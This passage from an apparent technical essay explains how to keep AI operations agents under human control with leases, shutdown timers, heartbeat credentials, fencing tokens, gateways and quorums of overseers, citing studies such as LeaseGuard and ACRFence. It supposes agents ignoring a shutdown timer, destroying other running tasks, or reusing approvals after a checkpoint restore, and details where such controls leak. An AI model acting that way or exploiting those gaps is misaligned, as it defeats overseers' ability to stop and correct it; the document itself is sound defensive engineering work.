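One solution is to use two leases. The engineer's console renews one automatically every few seconds, and the engineer confirms the other about every half hour. The gateway accepts commands only while both are valid. The first expires soon after the laptop crashes, and the second expires if the engineer has fallen asleep. Automatic renewal alone would show only that the laptop was on. Gray and Cheriton describe a mild version of this problem, in which an idle workstation keeps renewing leases on files it isn't using and delays others who want to change them.

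A long lease does little harm while the holder can still respond. If the service owner asks for control and the engineer agrees, the handover takes seconds. An engineer who finishes early can give the lease back. The full term matters only when the holder is unreachable, so it should depend on how long the company can tolerate waiting.

The term can also vary with what the lease covers. Gray and Cheriton suggest choosing it file by file, with a term of zero for files that many workstations change. Similarly, an engineer might have four hours to run queries but only five minutes to delete logs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting the number of operations, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in a short time. An agent making four calls a second can make 2,400 in ten minutes, so a lease that allows five deletions in ten minutes is much safer than one that allows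 unlimited deletions in the same period.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, allowed highly autonomous work in its September 2025 version only within an agreed scope that included a shutdown timer. When the time was up, the model had to stop all activity unless someone had approved a renewal. The requirement probably still applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention the timer among the changes made on 18 August 2026, though they refer to "a few other small changes", and Mowshowitz found the October revision similar in practice to the version before it.

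The shutdown timer is effectively a lease, but it relies on the model to stop. A model that ignored the timer, or lost track of how long it had been working, would still have valid credentials. The company can fix this by making the credentials expire when the timer runs out.

### What the agent should do on expiry

When a lease runs out, the agent should start nothing new that depends on it, and it should bring work already under way to its safe state. The purge of customer accounts can stop between batches. A database move is harder to stop safely. Suppose the agent has made the old server read-only so that the copy on the new server will match. If it halts then, customers can't place orders, whereas finishing the move would take two minutes and undoing it one.

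A lease can give the agent time to wind down by having two deadlines. At the first, the agent stops taking new steps and uses the remaining time, the reserve, to reach its safe state. At the second, the gateway refuses everything. With a 30-minute lease and a five-minute reserve, the agent would begin winding down at minute 25 if nobody had renewed the lease. The reserve must be long enough for the slowest way of winding down, and it reduces the agent's working time unless the company accepts a longer lease.

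Winding down can also run past the end of the lease. The gateway could keep a short list of steps that the agent may take without a controller, such as making the old server writable again. It would have to delay the next lease until those steps were complete, or at least notify the next controller of them. Otherwise the next controller might wipe the old server just as the agent was putting it back into service.

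Some tasks have no safe moment to stop. If the agent is continuously adjusting how many requests reach an overloaded database, removing the limit could bring the database down. A better safe state would keep the database protected after the agent stops making decisions, either by leaving the last setting in place or by handing over to a simple program that applies a fixed limit.

Renewing in time avoids all this, but whoever renews should first look at what the agent is doing. A renewal extends the agent's authority but doesn't confirm that the facts behind an earlier approval are still true.

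### LeaseGuard's test on running tasks

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives leases to running tasks instead of to people. It addresses the problem of agents that complete a new job by destroying someone else's, for example by killing a healthy program because it occupies a network port the new job needs. Administrator rights let an agent do this even when it isn't entitled to.

LeaseGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the computer. When the agent proposes an action, LeaseGuard checks whether another task holds a lease on the resource and is still healthy. If so, LeaseGuard blocks any action that would destroy that task, unless the request carries a one-time permission to destroy it. Where possible, LeaseGuard offers an alternative, such as a different port, or allows the action but limits how much capacity it can use.

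The main test used 60 conflict scenarios and two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B. The models picked actions from a fixed list. The results below are averages for the two models:

| Protection | Running task displaced | Both tasks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Prompt telling the model to preserve running tasks | 73.3% | 21.7% |
| Ban on destructive operations | 0% | 10.8% |
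| Mutex | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |

A mutex, a lock that lets only one request through at a time, made no difference here because it put the requests in order and then let the destructive one run. The ban protected running tasks as well as LeaseGuard did, but it also blocked most of the new jobs.

LeaseGuard's zero is expected, since the program exists to block such actions and every action in the test had to pass through it. The 91.7% is more informative because it shows that the agents could usually do the new job another way. LeaseGuard's alternatives worked in 73 of the 81 cases in which the agent needed a second try. The 73.3% for the cautionary prompt is weak evidence about current agents, since both models were tiny and a larger one might follow the prompt better.

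In a separate test, a healthy task missed its renewal, and when its lease expired, LeaseGuard allowed another task to destroy it. In the 1989 design, the workstation has its own clock and stops using its copy when the lease ends, so nobody is relying on the old file by the time the server makes the change. A running database, however, doesn't stop when its lease lapses, so expiry alone doesn't make it safe to take over the resource.

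Zhu and colleagues suggest more reliable renewal, a grace period for tasks that still appear healthy, or a trusted supervisor that reports whether the task is alive. But a health check brings back some of the uncertainty about whether a silent task has died. A false report of failure leaves a healthy task open to takeover, and a false report of health delays the takeover of a dead one. The check also has to establish who holds the lease. An earlier version of LeaseGuard accepted a forged task name and let the impostor displace the real task, so the next version also checked the principal behind the name.

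### Passing authority to sub-agents

The operations agent may start other agents to do parts of a job, and each needs some authority of its own. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, requires that a sub-agent's authority end no later than its parent's. If the engineer's lease ends at 10:00, the operations agent's authority under it also ends by 10:00, and so does that of a backup agent it has started. Under AOS, a sub-agent also may not have wider permissions than its parent, and the combined budgets of all sub-agents running at once may not exceed what the parent has left.

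Without nested end times, cutting off a deep chain can take much longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers giving every agent a token that lasts five minutes before it needs refreshing. If each agent learns of a revocation only when it asks its own parent for a new token, the delay grows with the depth of the chain, and a chain of four could take twenty minutes to shut down. When the end times are nested, all four stop together, though deeper agents get slightly shorter terms because every level loses some time to messages and clock error.

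Copying an agent can also create a split brain if both copies inherit the same lease. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and run in one place. It produces two modified versions of itself, and each inherits the full grant. Together they can spend 200 units and run in two places, although neither exceeds its own limit. In Zhu and Wang's design, the successors share what remains of the original grant, and a single indivisible step activates them and cuts off the old version. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both the old and new versions running.

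### Agents with more than one source of authority

A sub-agent may work for several principals. Suppose the on-call engineer and the scheduling agent have each authorized the same backup agent, and the engineer's authorization then ends. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent each authorization as an arrow from one party to another. If G is the whole network of arrows and e is the arrow being removed, the agents that should lose authority are

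reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where reach means all agents that a chain of valid arrows connects to an original source of authority, and the backslash means "except". The backup agent keeps working because the scheduling agent's arrow still reaches it.

Two simpler methods get this wrong. One cuts off everyone downstream of the removed arrow, which would stop the nightly backups. The other follows the arrows only within one organization, so it misses sub-agents in other organizations. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. The first method cut off the affected agent in all 320 cases where it had a second valid authorization, while VERA did so in none. The second method missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have extended to another organization.

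If the engineer's and the scheduling agent's authorizations of the backup agent are removed at the same time, software that checks each removal separately will leave the backup agent running, because each check still counts the other authorization. In random networks, Liu and colleagues found that checking removals separately missed at least one party that should have lost authority in about 21% of batches. Their rule also assumes that any one authorization is enough. A company that requires both the engineer and the service owner to agree would need a different rule, which stops the agent when either authorization is lost.

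If the backup agent keeps running, it shouldn't finish a deletion the engineer already ordered merely because the scheduling agent still trusts it to make backups. In their work on revocation, Zhu and Wang require a new authorization decision before a job can continue under another principal's authority. The new decision must not widen the job.

### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

If every effect passes through one gateway and the gateway holds the authority record, a revocation can apply from the next request. But many systems check a credential without contacting whoever issued it. A common kind is the OAuth access token, which lets one program use another's services and often lasts an hour. If the company shuts down the operations agent just after its sub-agents receive such tokens, the sub-agents can keep using them for most of that hour.

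Deochake's heartbeat-bound credentials shorten this period. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every Δh seconds. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to each request, and the receiving system checks the signature and the age using its own clock. When the parent stops, the heartbeats stop too, and soon no sub-agent can get a request accepted. Nobody has to deliver a stop order to them. The longest time a sub-agent can keep acting after its parent's revocation is

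W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the greatest age the receiving system accepts and ε is the clock error. The Δh is there because the system counts age in whole heartbeat intervals. With W_max = 30 seconds, Δh = 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds, compared with 3,600 for an hour-long token.

Deochake tested this by shutting down an agent that directed five worker agents. With ordinary tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats on a shorter setting, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In a four-level hierarchy, all 48 agents below the top lost access within 16 seconds. The tests mostly stayed within the calculated limits, although one three-level hierarchy took 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8.

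The formula assumes that the receiving system's clock isn't far behind. When Deochake set the clock back 30 seconds, agents could act for 70 seconds after revocation. If the clock runs ahead, the system cuts off legitimate agents early. The method also fails if an attacker steals the parent's signing key, because the attacker can then produce new heartbeats. Like any automatic renewal, a heartbeat shows only that the parent is running, not that it is behaving well or that a person is watching it.

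Lost heartbeats can lock out agents that nobody has revoked. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, the system wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when it accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds. Some of these refusals probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat and so had none to show. At 1% loss, the simulation still recorded a few refusals, even though no agent missed two heartbeats in a row. Sending an agent its first heartbeat along with its credential would probably prevent those refusals.

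VERA leaves the delivery of revocations to other software, but Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the exposure as the number of operations an agent may perform without authority. That number is at most v(TTL + δ_prop), where v is the agent's operations per second, TTL ("time to live") is how many seconds its credential lasts, and δ_prop is how many seconds the revocation takes to arrive. Deochake's five workers together made about four calls a second. At that rate, an hour-long token allows about 14,000 calls even with no delay in delivery, while the 40-second limit allows about 160.

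These figures count requests that the receiving system accepts, but the last effect can come later. A database statement that begins in the final second of a 60-second lease and may run for 30 seconds extends the exposure to about 90 seconds. In the AOS architecture, each delegation record includes the longest delay its issuer will tolerate, and the architecture recommends short grants and live checks for high-risk actions. For some outside services, an issuer can't truthfully state such a limit. Zhu and Wang proved that if a service offers no way to inspect its pending work, block it or let it expire, no observer can reliably tell whether a revoked agent's last action has finished or is still pending.

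## Fencing: refusing commands from a controller that has been replaced

A controller that hasn't noticed its lease has expired can keep sending commands. Jarmak makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* under the heading "A lease is not write authority". With fencing, the system that carries out commands refuses any from a controller that has lost its authority.

### Tokens 33 and 34

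*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the best-known example. A program, client 1, takes out a lease on a shared file and receives the number 33, its *fencing token* (another name for an epoch). It then freezes, and its lease expires. Client 2 takes out the next lease, receives 34 and sends that number with its write to the file. When client 1 resumes, it has no sign that time has passed, so it sends its own write with the number 33. The storage server refuses it because it has already processed a write numbered 34. The number rises every time the lock service grants the lock, so a replaced holder always has a lower number than its successor.

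Such freezes happen in many programming languages, which pause a program to reclaim memory it no longer uses. Kleppmann notes that some pauses have lasted several minutes. The database HBase once had this bug. A slow network has the same effect. In a 2012 incident at GitHub, network delays held up messages for about 90 seconds, long enough for a lease to run out while a write was in transit.

Fencing needs no clock, and the storage server keeps only one number per file. But someone has to build the check into the server, which isn't always worth the trouble. If two agents both compile the same weekly report, the company wastes a few cents, and an ordinary lock is good enough. Kleppmann recommends tokens when a failed lock would cause damage, for example by letting two agents restructure the orders database at once.

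### Why the check and the write must be one step

The rule is short:

```
begin transaction
    if command.epoch < resource.epoch:
        refuse the command
    else:
        resource.epoch = command.epoch
        carry out the command
end transaction
```

The transaction makes the check and the write a single indivisible step. Without it, another command can slip in between:

1. A command with epoch 17 arrives. The stored epoch is 17, so the command passes the check.
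2. Before it writes anything, a command with epoch 18 arrives, passes the check, raises the stored epoch to 18 and writes.
3. The command with epoch 17 now writes too, and overwrites its successor's work.

With the transaction, the old command either finishes before the new one starts or finds the number 18 and fails. Kleppmann wants tokens on every access to the resource, including reads. Otherwise the new holder could read the file, the old holder could change it, and the new holder could then overwrite that change without having read it.

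The receiving system should accept only epoch numbers that the authority record has issued, and only from the party the record names. Otherwise, if an agent mistakenly sent epoch 9,000, the rule above would accept it and then refuse commands from everyone else. *DHSched* (2026), a system for running live avatars on shared graphics processors, checks both the number and the sender when a worker claims an avatar. Its controller returns one error if the worker's epoch is old and another if the epoch is current but belongs to a different worker.

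### The shift change again

In the earlier shift change, the night engineer's command reached the agent six minutes after the day engineer took over, and the agent followed it, sending customers' orders to a half-built server. With fencing, the agent would have refused the command because the night engineer had been replaced.

- **08:57:30** The night engineer orders the agent to move the orders database to its standby. The engineer's console stamps the order with epoch 17. The connection drops.
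- **09:00:00** The authority record names the day engineer and raises the epoch to 18. The gateway stores the new number.
- **09:03:00** The day engineer has the agent wipe the standby, under epoch 18.
- **09:06:12** The night engineer's laptop reconnects and sends the order.
- **09:06:15** The agent passes the order on with epoch 17. The gateway refuses it and tells both engineers why.

This works only if the console stamps the order with an epoch number when the engineer gives it. If the agent stamped orders on arrival, this one would carry epoch 18 and be accepted. Each step the agent takes must also carry the epoch number of the order that prompted it. Ordinary software should copy the number to each step, since a language model could drop or change it.

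The gateway must also record the new epoch at the handover. In Kleppmann's example, the storage server receives token 34 only when client 2 first uses it. If the gateway worked that way and the laptop had reconnected at 09:01, the gateway would still have had epoch 17 recorded and would have allowed the move. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* prevents this by requiring every gateway to install the new epoch before the new holder may act.

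Jarmak puts the check at the protected target because a check in the scheduler would come too early. A freeze or a network failure can make the scheduler's information about which worker is active wrong. A command with a current epoch must still pass further checks, since the day engineer can give a bad order under epoch 18. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that an unchanged epoch doesn't show that the approval for a particular request is still valid, so its design tracks approvals with separate version numbers.

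### Sequencers, waiting and power switches

Google had a form of fencing ten years before Kleppmann's article. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby Lock Service for Loosely-Coupled Distributed Systems*, described a service that let Google's programs agree on which of them held a lock. The lock holder could obtain a *sequencer*, a short string that included the lock's generation number, and send it with each request. Servers were supposed to reject requests with an outdated sequencer.

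Many servers had no code for checking sequencers, so Chubby also offered a cruder protection called *lock-delay*. When a holder crashed or stopped responding, Chubby let no one else take the lock for a set period of up to a minute, which gave the old holder's requests time to arrive before a new holder started work. Lock-delay relies on a guess about how late a message can be, and GitHub's 90-second delay would have exceeded the one-minute limit. It is still useful for outside services that can't check epochs. After an unplanned handover, the company's gateway could wait two minutes before letting the new controller send any emails.

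Cluster engineers often use a blunter method called STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". The standby server tells a remotely controlled power switch to cut the first server's power, and takes over only after the switch confirms that the power is off. If the switch doesn't respond, the standby has to wait, because the first server might still be running. This method works even if the first server's software is broken, and the disk doesn't have to check anything. In a milder version, the standby tells the shared disk to stop accepting writes from the first server.

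For an AI agent, cutting the power corresponds to killing its process. That prevents new requests from the process, but it doesn't recall requests already sent or stop sub-agents on other machines. A supervisor program that restarts crashed software may also bring the agent back within seconds, with its old instructions. Killing the agent is too broad for a shift change, because it would stop the nightly backups along with the night engineer's orders. It also wouldn't prevent the night engineer from sending more commands from a laptop or phone.

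Revoking credentials is closer to having the disk reject one server. It works even if nobody can reach the agent's machine, as long as the receiving system checks whether a credential is still valid. But if the company revokes the agent's only database password, it also blocks the day engineer's orders. It is better for the gateway to use a new credential for each epoch and cancel the old one at the handover. This gives some protection even if the database can't compare epoch numbers.

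A system can also cut off a replaced process's input. In *DHSched*, an old worker can keep running after a handover until the system cleans it up, but the controller stops sending it new text and commands. This suits an avatar, which has nothing to do without new input. An operations agent that already has a plan and a password can do a lot of damage without further instructions, so the company has to check its output.

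### Kleppmann and Sanfilippo

Kleppmann's example was part of an argument against Redlock, a method for locking a resource using five servers that run the data store Redis. A client holds the lock if at least three of the five grant it. Kleppmann objected that Redlock labels each lock with a random value instead of a rising number, so a storage server can't determine which of two holders is newer. Redlock also depends on the servers' clocks. Suppose client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C, then C's clock jumps forward, making C's grant expire early. Client 2 can now get the lock from C, D and E, and both clients will act as if they hold it.

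Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He agreed that Redis should time its locks with a clock that nobody can reset. With such a clock, Redlock needs only machines that count seconds at roughly the same rate. He also had a good answer to another of Kleppmann's cases, in which a client freezes while the servers' grants are on their way to it. A Redlock client checks the time again after collecting the grants and discards the lock if too much time has passed. A freeze after that check is still dangerous, as it is with any lock that expires.

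The argument about tokens is more relevant to agents. Sanfilippo asked why anyone would need a strong lock if the storage could already sort out conflicting writes. He also argued that if a token is needed, a random one will do. The client writes its token onto the resource when it starts work, and the storage accepts its final write only if that token is still there. If client 2 starts work while client 1 is frozen, client 2's token replaces client 1's, so client 1's write fails.

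But this goes wrong if client 1 freezes *before* it marks the resource and wakes up after client 2 has started. Client 1 then replaces client 2's token with its own and completes its write, while client 2's write fails. The two clients' work doesn't get mixed up, which may be enough for a file but isn't enough for authority, because the replaced controller has overridden the current one. Kleppmann's method is the right one for agents on this point, because it prevents the problem by using rising numbers as tokens, so the storage can reject 33 as older than 34.

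Sanfilippo's strongest objection is that many resources can't check tokens. People use locks to control access to outside services and even to coordinate moving physical objects. Mail companies and forklifts, for example, don't compare epoch numbers. Kleppmann wrote that Sanfilippo "makes some good points" but stood by the original conclusions.

### A gateway with the only credentials

The usual solution is to put a gateway in front of the outside service and give only the gateway the credentials. The gateway checks epochs, which the mail company does not do, and the agent has no other way to send mail. The same arrangement works for payments, cloud servers, and machinery that takes commands over a network.

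This requires complete mediation, which people can break as easily as agents can. If the service owner can send a mailing from the mail company's website, that mailing bypasses the gateway. Complete mediation is even harder for physical objects, because anyone standing next to a valve can turn it.

A gateway also can't make its check and the outside effect a single step, because they happen on different machines. Like client 1, it can freeze after a command passes the check. Even if it sends the request at once, the network may be slow:

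- **08:59:58** The gateway accepts an order under epoch 17 to tell 200 customers that the store will close tonight for maintenance. It sends the request to the mail company.
- **09:00:00** The epoch rises to 18.
- **09:00:20** The day engineer calls off the maintenance.
- **09:01:30** The delayed request arrives, and the mail company sends 200 emails announcing it.

Customers received a false announcement even though the gateway followed every rule. For the company's own database, the gateway can fix this by passing the epoch along, so that the database can check it in the same transaction as the write. For requests to the mail company, the gateway can keep a list of those that have had no reply. At a handover, it can wait briefly for those replies, then show the new controller any requests that are still unanswered.

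Zhu and Wang build such a list into their design for revoking the authority of long-running agents. When the system revokes an agent's authority, it freezes the list of messages already in transit, so that nobody can later pass off a new command as an old one. The receiving system signs a receipt for each action it accepted before the fence took effect. Work that nobody can account for gets the status "unknown". With this design, the day engineer would have started the shift knowing that one mailing might still go out, and could have checked before calling off the maintenance. But no gateway can recall requests that have already left it, so Sanfilippo's objection still holds for those.

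### When nobody knows whether an action happened

If the connection fails just after the gateway sends a payment, the gateway can't determine whether the payment went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* shows how treating a missing reply as a failure can lead to overspending. A company authorizes two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply is lost, so the controller declares A dead and returns its unused allowance to the pool. B spends that allowance as well. Then A's payment goes through, and the company has made three payments instead of two. Raising the epoch wouldn't have prevented this if the bank had already accepted A's request, because a fence blocks only new requests.

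Many services let a sender attach an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies one request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns its earlier result instead of repeating the action, so the gateway can safely retry a payment. The key doesn't help if two workers use different keys for the same job, or if someone reuses a key with a different amount. In the budget design, the key comes from a fixed record of the job and its exact effect, and the gateway rejects any request that reuses a key with different details.

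When the outcome remains uncertain, the design counts the allowance as spent. The company gets it back only with proof that the receiving system never accepted the request and never will. A signed receipt showing that the payment went through confirms that the allowance was spent. If neither arrives, the company can write off the allowance permanently, and a late receipt then goes into the log without releasing any money. This ensures that spending never exceeds the limit, but it can tie up funds for payments that never happened.

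The designers proved that the limit holds if every payment goes through the gateway and the gateway's records survive a crash. It also held in every test they ran, which simulated crashes, duplicate messages and network failures. The tests didn't include an outside payment company, and the guarantee depends heavily on what such a company offers. If its service accepts fences and allows lookups of past requests, the gateway can eventually determine what happened. If the service only issues receipts, some allowances may stay locked permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the books will balance but may not match what happened.

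### Credentials the agent has acquired

Fencing off a controller doesn't automatically fence off whatever the agent obtained on that controller's authority. Suppose the night engineer has the agent rent a cloud server to hold a copy of the logs, and the provider sends back an administrator's key. The engineer's authority ends at 09:00, but the key still works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between sessions, found almost no work on making such credentials expire once the authority behind them ends.

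*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes holding every new credential in quarantine until software has established what it can do. The agent gets a reference that works only through the gateway, instead of the key itself, and at each use the gateway checks that every grant the key depends on is still current. When a grant ends, the system must fence everything that depends on it in the same transaction, because otherwise a crash partway through could leave the key working after the engineer's authority has ended. If the day engineer wants to keep the server, the key needs a new grant.

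A refund doesn't end the authority either. An agent might cancel the rental and be refunded while the key continues to work. Zhu and Wang therefore record payment, delivery and authority separately, so the system can show a purchase as refunded and its credential as still active.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a trial with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started a container without authorization. The researchers chose the cases in advance, so the results show that the software follows its rules but are weaker evidence that those rules would catch everything a real cloud provider might hand over. The design also can't protect against a provider that sends a working key straight to the agent.

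### Copied and restored agents

Agent software often saves *checkpoints*, records of its state from which it can resume after a crash or a pause. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the agent's memory but doesn't unsend emails it sent after the checkpoint. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five toolkits for building agents handle this. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated finished work after a crash but not after a planned pause. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation.

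Idempotency keys are a weaker safeguard for AI agents than for ordinary programs. An ordinary program can retry a payment with an identical request, but a language model rewrites the request and may make up a new reference number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent using Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services repeated a completed action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Software outside the model should therefore create the key and store it where a restore can't erase it.

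A restored agent can also recover authority it has already used up. Suppose a manager approves a single deletion, the agent carries it out, and someone then restores the agent to its state just before the deletion. The agent again holds an approval that looks unused. Zheng and colleagues found that such approvals worked a second time if the server checked only that they were genuine, but a server that kept its own record of used approvals refused them all. They propose logging irreversible actions outside the agent and having a second language model judge whether a new request repeats an old one. They haven't tested this remedy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge.

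An epoch catches these cases only if authority has changed hands since the checkpoint. The restored agent then still has the old number in its memory, and the gateway refuses its commands. If there has been no handover, the old number is still current and the commands pass. Giving each running copy of the agent its own number fixes this. In Zhu and Wang's design for agents that modify themselves, a restored agent always gets a new number, even if it is identical to an earlier version, and it does not get back any budget it has spent. Each agent's record also lists its ancestors, so if the company revokes an agent, the gateway refuses all its descendants, including any that were switched off at the time and come back later.

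If the company restores the authority record from the previous night's backup, the epoch drops from 18 to 17, and the night engineer's old order becomes valid again. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of a similar fault in Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, where a single-use token reappeared after a restore. After restoring the record, the company should set the epoch higher than any number it could have issued before.

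Copies can also cause trouble by running at the same time. Khan had several processes resume the same paused job after a person had approved its next action. In 36 of 40 setups, every process carried out the action, so one approval for one payment could have produced as many payments as there were processes. In the other four, the share of processes that carried it out was above 93%. The action was also repeated when the processes ran on separate machines, and slower actions left more time for a second process to start the same one. Khan fixed this by making each process first claim the approval in a shared database, which accepted one claim and rejected the rest.

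## Consensus and quorums: agreeing on who is in control

Fencing fails if two controllers hold the same epoch number. Suppose the company keeps the authority record on two servers, in case one breaks, and the link between them fails. The day engineer asks one server for control, the service owner asks the other, and both receive epoch 18. Both numbers are genuine and neither is older, so the gateway accepts commands from both people.

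To rule this out, every copy of the record needs the same entries in the same order, because granting the owner control and then revoking it leaves a different controller than revoking it and then granting it. *Consensus* is this kind of agreement among machines that may crash or lose messages. For years the standard method was Lamport's Paxos. Ongaro and Ousterhout spent almost a year trying to understand Paxos before *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014) introduced their simpler method, Raft. Of 43 students who learned both methods, 33 did better on questions about Raft than on questions about Paxos.

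### Electing a leader in Raft

Raft runs on a small group of servers, typically five. One server, the leader, handles every change, and the others, its followers, copy its log of entries. Raft divides time into numbered *terms*, each with at most one leader. The leader writes the authority record, whose entries name the agent's controller and the epoch, but it is not the controller itself.

Suppose servers A to E hold the record and A leads in term 4. Then a network fault separates A and B from C, D and E.

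1. A's heartbeats stop reaching C, D and E. Each follower waits for a random time, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, so one usually times out before the others.
2. C times out first. It raises its term to 5, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes.
3. D and E vote for C. A server casts only one vote per term, for the first qualified candidate that asks.
4. With three votes out of five, C has a majority and becomes leader.
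5. The day engineer asks C for control. C copies the new entry to D and E, which makes three copies, and confirms the handover.
6. A still acts as the leader of term 4. The service owner asks A for control, but A can copy the entry only to B. Two copies are not a majority, so A never confirms.
7. The network recovers. A receives a message with term 5 in it and becomes a follower. C replaces A's unconfirmed entry with its own.

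For a while, two servers acted as leader, but only one of them could change the record. If two candidates split the votes and neither gets three, the term ends without a leader, and the servers try again after new random waits.

The method depends on a fact about majorities, which has a two-line proof:

- Two majorities of a group of n members each contain more than n/2 members, so their sizes add up to more than n.
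- If they had no member in common, the group would have more than n members, which is impossible.

Two candidates can't both win term 5, because some server would have had to vote twice. The overlap between majorities also preserves earlier decisions. If A, B and C have stored a confirmed entry ending the night engineer's authority, any later leader needs a vote from at least one of them. A server does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so the new leader always has that entry.

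Each server must save its term and its vote to disk before it replies. Otherwise D could vote for C, restart, and vote for E in the same term, and C and E could both reach three votes. An entry left over from an earlier term can be overwritten even if three servers have it, so a new leader treats such entries as final only after it has confirmed an entry from its own term. A leader that has lost contact, like A, could give an outdated answer about who is in control, so a leader should check with a majority before answering.

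Unlike a lease, Raft doesn't need accurate clocks to stay safe. Bad timing can only delay it or cause extra elections.

### One person and one agent

Suppose the engineer's console and the agent's server each hold a copy of the record and vote on every change. A majority of two is two, so both must approve. If the engineer's train enters a tunnel and the console loses its connection, nobody can transfer control to the service owner. If the agent's server stops responding, the engineer can't record that the agent's authority has ended. Letting either side decide alone removes the delay but permits split brain. The engineer could record that the database move is off while the agent records that the engineer is unavailable and that the move continues under the scheduling agent.

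No protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness for a replicated service if half or more of its servers may crash, according to a proof on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023). This is true even if the network eventually becomes reliable, as long as nobody knows when. A service with two servers therefore can't guarantee both if even one may crash.

Adding a third voter, such as the service owner, lets any two of the three decide. The group can then decide if one member is unavailable, but in the middle of the night two may well be unavailable.

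A *neutral witness* votes but gives no commands. Microsoft's *Understanding cluster and pool quorum* requires one for any two-server cluster, and it can be as simple as a file in cloud storage. The cluster then survives the loss of either server, but not the loss of a server and the witness together. A witness works less well when the voters are an engineer and an agent. If they lose contact with each other but can both reach the witness, its vote goes to whichever asks first, which favors the agent because software can ask faster than a person.

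That is a reason for a fixed rule that the person prevails, and clusters have an equivalent. Red Hat's *Configuring cluster quorum* describes a tie-breaker under which, after an even split, the half containing a chosen server continues and the other half stops. If the engineer's console is the chosen member, an agent that loses contact with it goes to its safe state. In effect, the engineer has the only vote. A two-server Windows cluster without a witness works the same way, because the software removes one server's vote. The cluster keeps running if the nonvoting server fails, but stops if the voting server fails. If the voting server shuts down in an orderly way, its vote passes to the other server. An engineer should likewise pass the vote to another person before going off duty.

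Some cluster features would be dangerous if people and agents shared votes. Windows recalculates the majority among the remaining servers after each failure, so a cluster that loses its machines one by one can end up running on a single server. If three people and an agent voted under this rule, the people could go to bed one after another and leave the agent as the only voter. Red Hat lets administrators lower the required number of votes by hand, but warns that the absent servers could then start up separately and corrupt the data. Administrators must first make sure that the absent machines are off and can't reach the shared disks. If the absent voter is an engineer, the company can suspend their credentials instead.

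Most companies can avoid the two-voter problem by giving votes to three or five record servers instead of to the engineer and the agent. The servers vote only on what the record contains, not on whether a command is wise, so a majority of them can't overrule the lawyers.

### Five overseers and a stop order

When no shared record exists, people may still have to decide by how many of them agree. Suppose five people supervise the agent by phone. Any s of them can order a stop, and any r can order a restart. The agent restarts with an empty memory, so only the people who ordered a stop know about it.

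Suppose any s of five overseers can stop an agent and any r of them can restart it. With s = 2 and r = 3, overseers 1 and 2 stop the agent because it is emailing the wrong customers. Overseers 3, 4 and 5 find it idle, assume it has crashed and restart it. A stop leaves 5 − s overseers who don't know about it, so every restart group includes someone who does only if r + s > 5.

| Needed to stop | Fewest needed to restart | Absences a restart can tolerate |
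|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |

A company will usually want stopping the agent to be easy. But if every restart must involve at least one of the people who stopped it, the number needed to stop the agent and the number needed to restart it must add up to more than the total number of overseers. If one person can stop it, everyone must agree to restart it, so a single overseer on holiday can keep it off for weeks. With five overseers, requiring two to stop it and four to restart it is a reasonable compromise. Databases with several copies apply the same inequality to reads and writes, so that every read reaches at least one copy with the latest write.

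The two groups share at least r + s − 5 people. With two to stop and four to restart, that may be only one person, who has to remember the stop and speak up. If any one overseer might forget or lie, the groups must share at least two people, so r + s must be at least 7, for example three to stop and four to restart. The shared member must also know of the stop before agreeing to the restart. If someone approved a restart at 10:00 and joined a stop at 10:02, the old approval could still be used at 10:05. A restart approval should therefore name the stop it lifts.

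A durable shared record makes most of this unnecessary. The gateway stores the stop on disk and refuses the agent's actions until a later entry lifts it. Anyone who wants to restart the agent first sees who stopped it and why, even if nobody from the original group is awake. The company could then let one person stop the agent and any two restart it. The overlap must now be between groups of servers, so three of the five must store the stop and a restart must consult three. If the gateway can't read the record, it has to refuse the restart, or the original problem returns during every outage.

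### What an agent can't find out when it is cut off

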